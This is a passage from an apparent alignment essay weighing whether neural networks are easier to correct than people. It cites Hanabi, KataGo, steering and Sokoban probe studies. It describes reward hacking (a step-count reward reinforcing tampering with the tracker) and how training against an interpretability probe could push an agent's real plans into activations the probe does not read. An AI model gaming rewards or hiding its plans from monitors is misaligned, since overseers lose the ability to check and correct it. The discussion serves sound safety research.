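People, however, can learn from a single sentence, as the players in Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi test did when they read the agent's convention. They also tend to apply a correction more widely than KataGo did after it was retrained on ring attacks. So although networks are easier to change precisely, people are often easier to correct in a way that carries over to new situations.

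Language models narrow this gap because they accept instructions in words, although the instruction-following tests show how often they can fail to follow them. The developer's full access to the weights does not help a user whose instruction the model does not follow, because only the developer can retrain it.

The argument from access also does not answer Byrnes's main question. A gradient shows how to change the weights to improve a score, but someone has to choose the score. If the score rewards recorded steps, following the gradient will reinforce tampering with the tracker as readily as exercise. A developer who can see every activation may still not know which ones matter, as Nagar and Tan's steering test showed.

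Access could help more if developers used it to judge an agent's plans before it acted. Byrnes objects that an ordinary reward arrives after the action, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible. In Sokoban, a developer can use probes to read the route for a box before the agent starts pushing it, and could reject a route that would trap the box. Byrnes suspects that the human brain's reward system similarly responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens. He considers this mechanism poorly understood, but here his own research would draw on the access that Belrose and Pope emphasise.

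Reading plans in this way would probably work better as a check than as part of the reward. A reward that depended on a probe would favour any change in the network that satisfied the probe, including one that moved the real plan to activations the probe doesn't read. This problem has not arisen with the Sokoban probes, because Bush and colleagues fitted them to a network that had already finished training.
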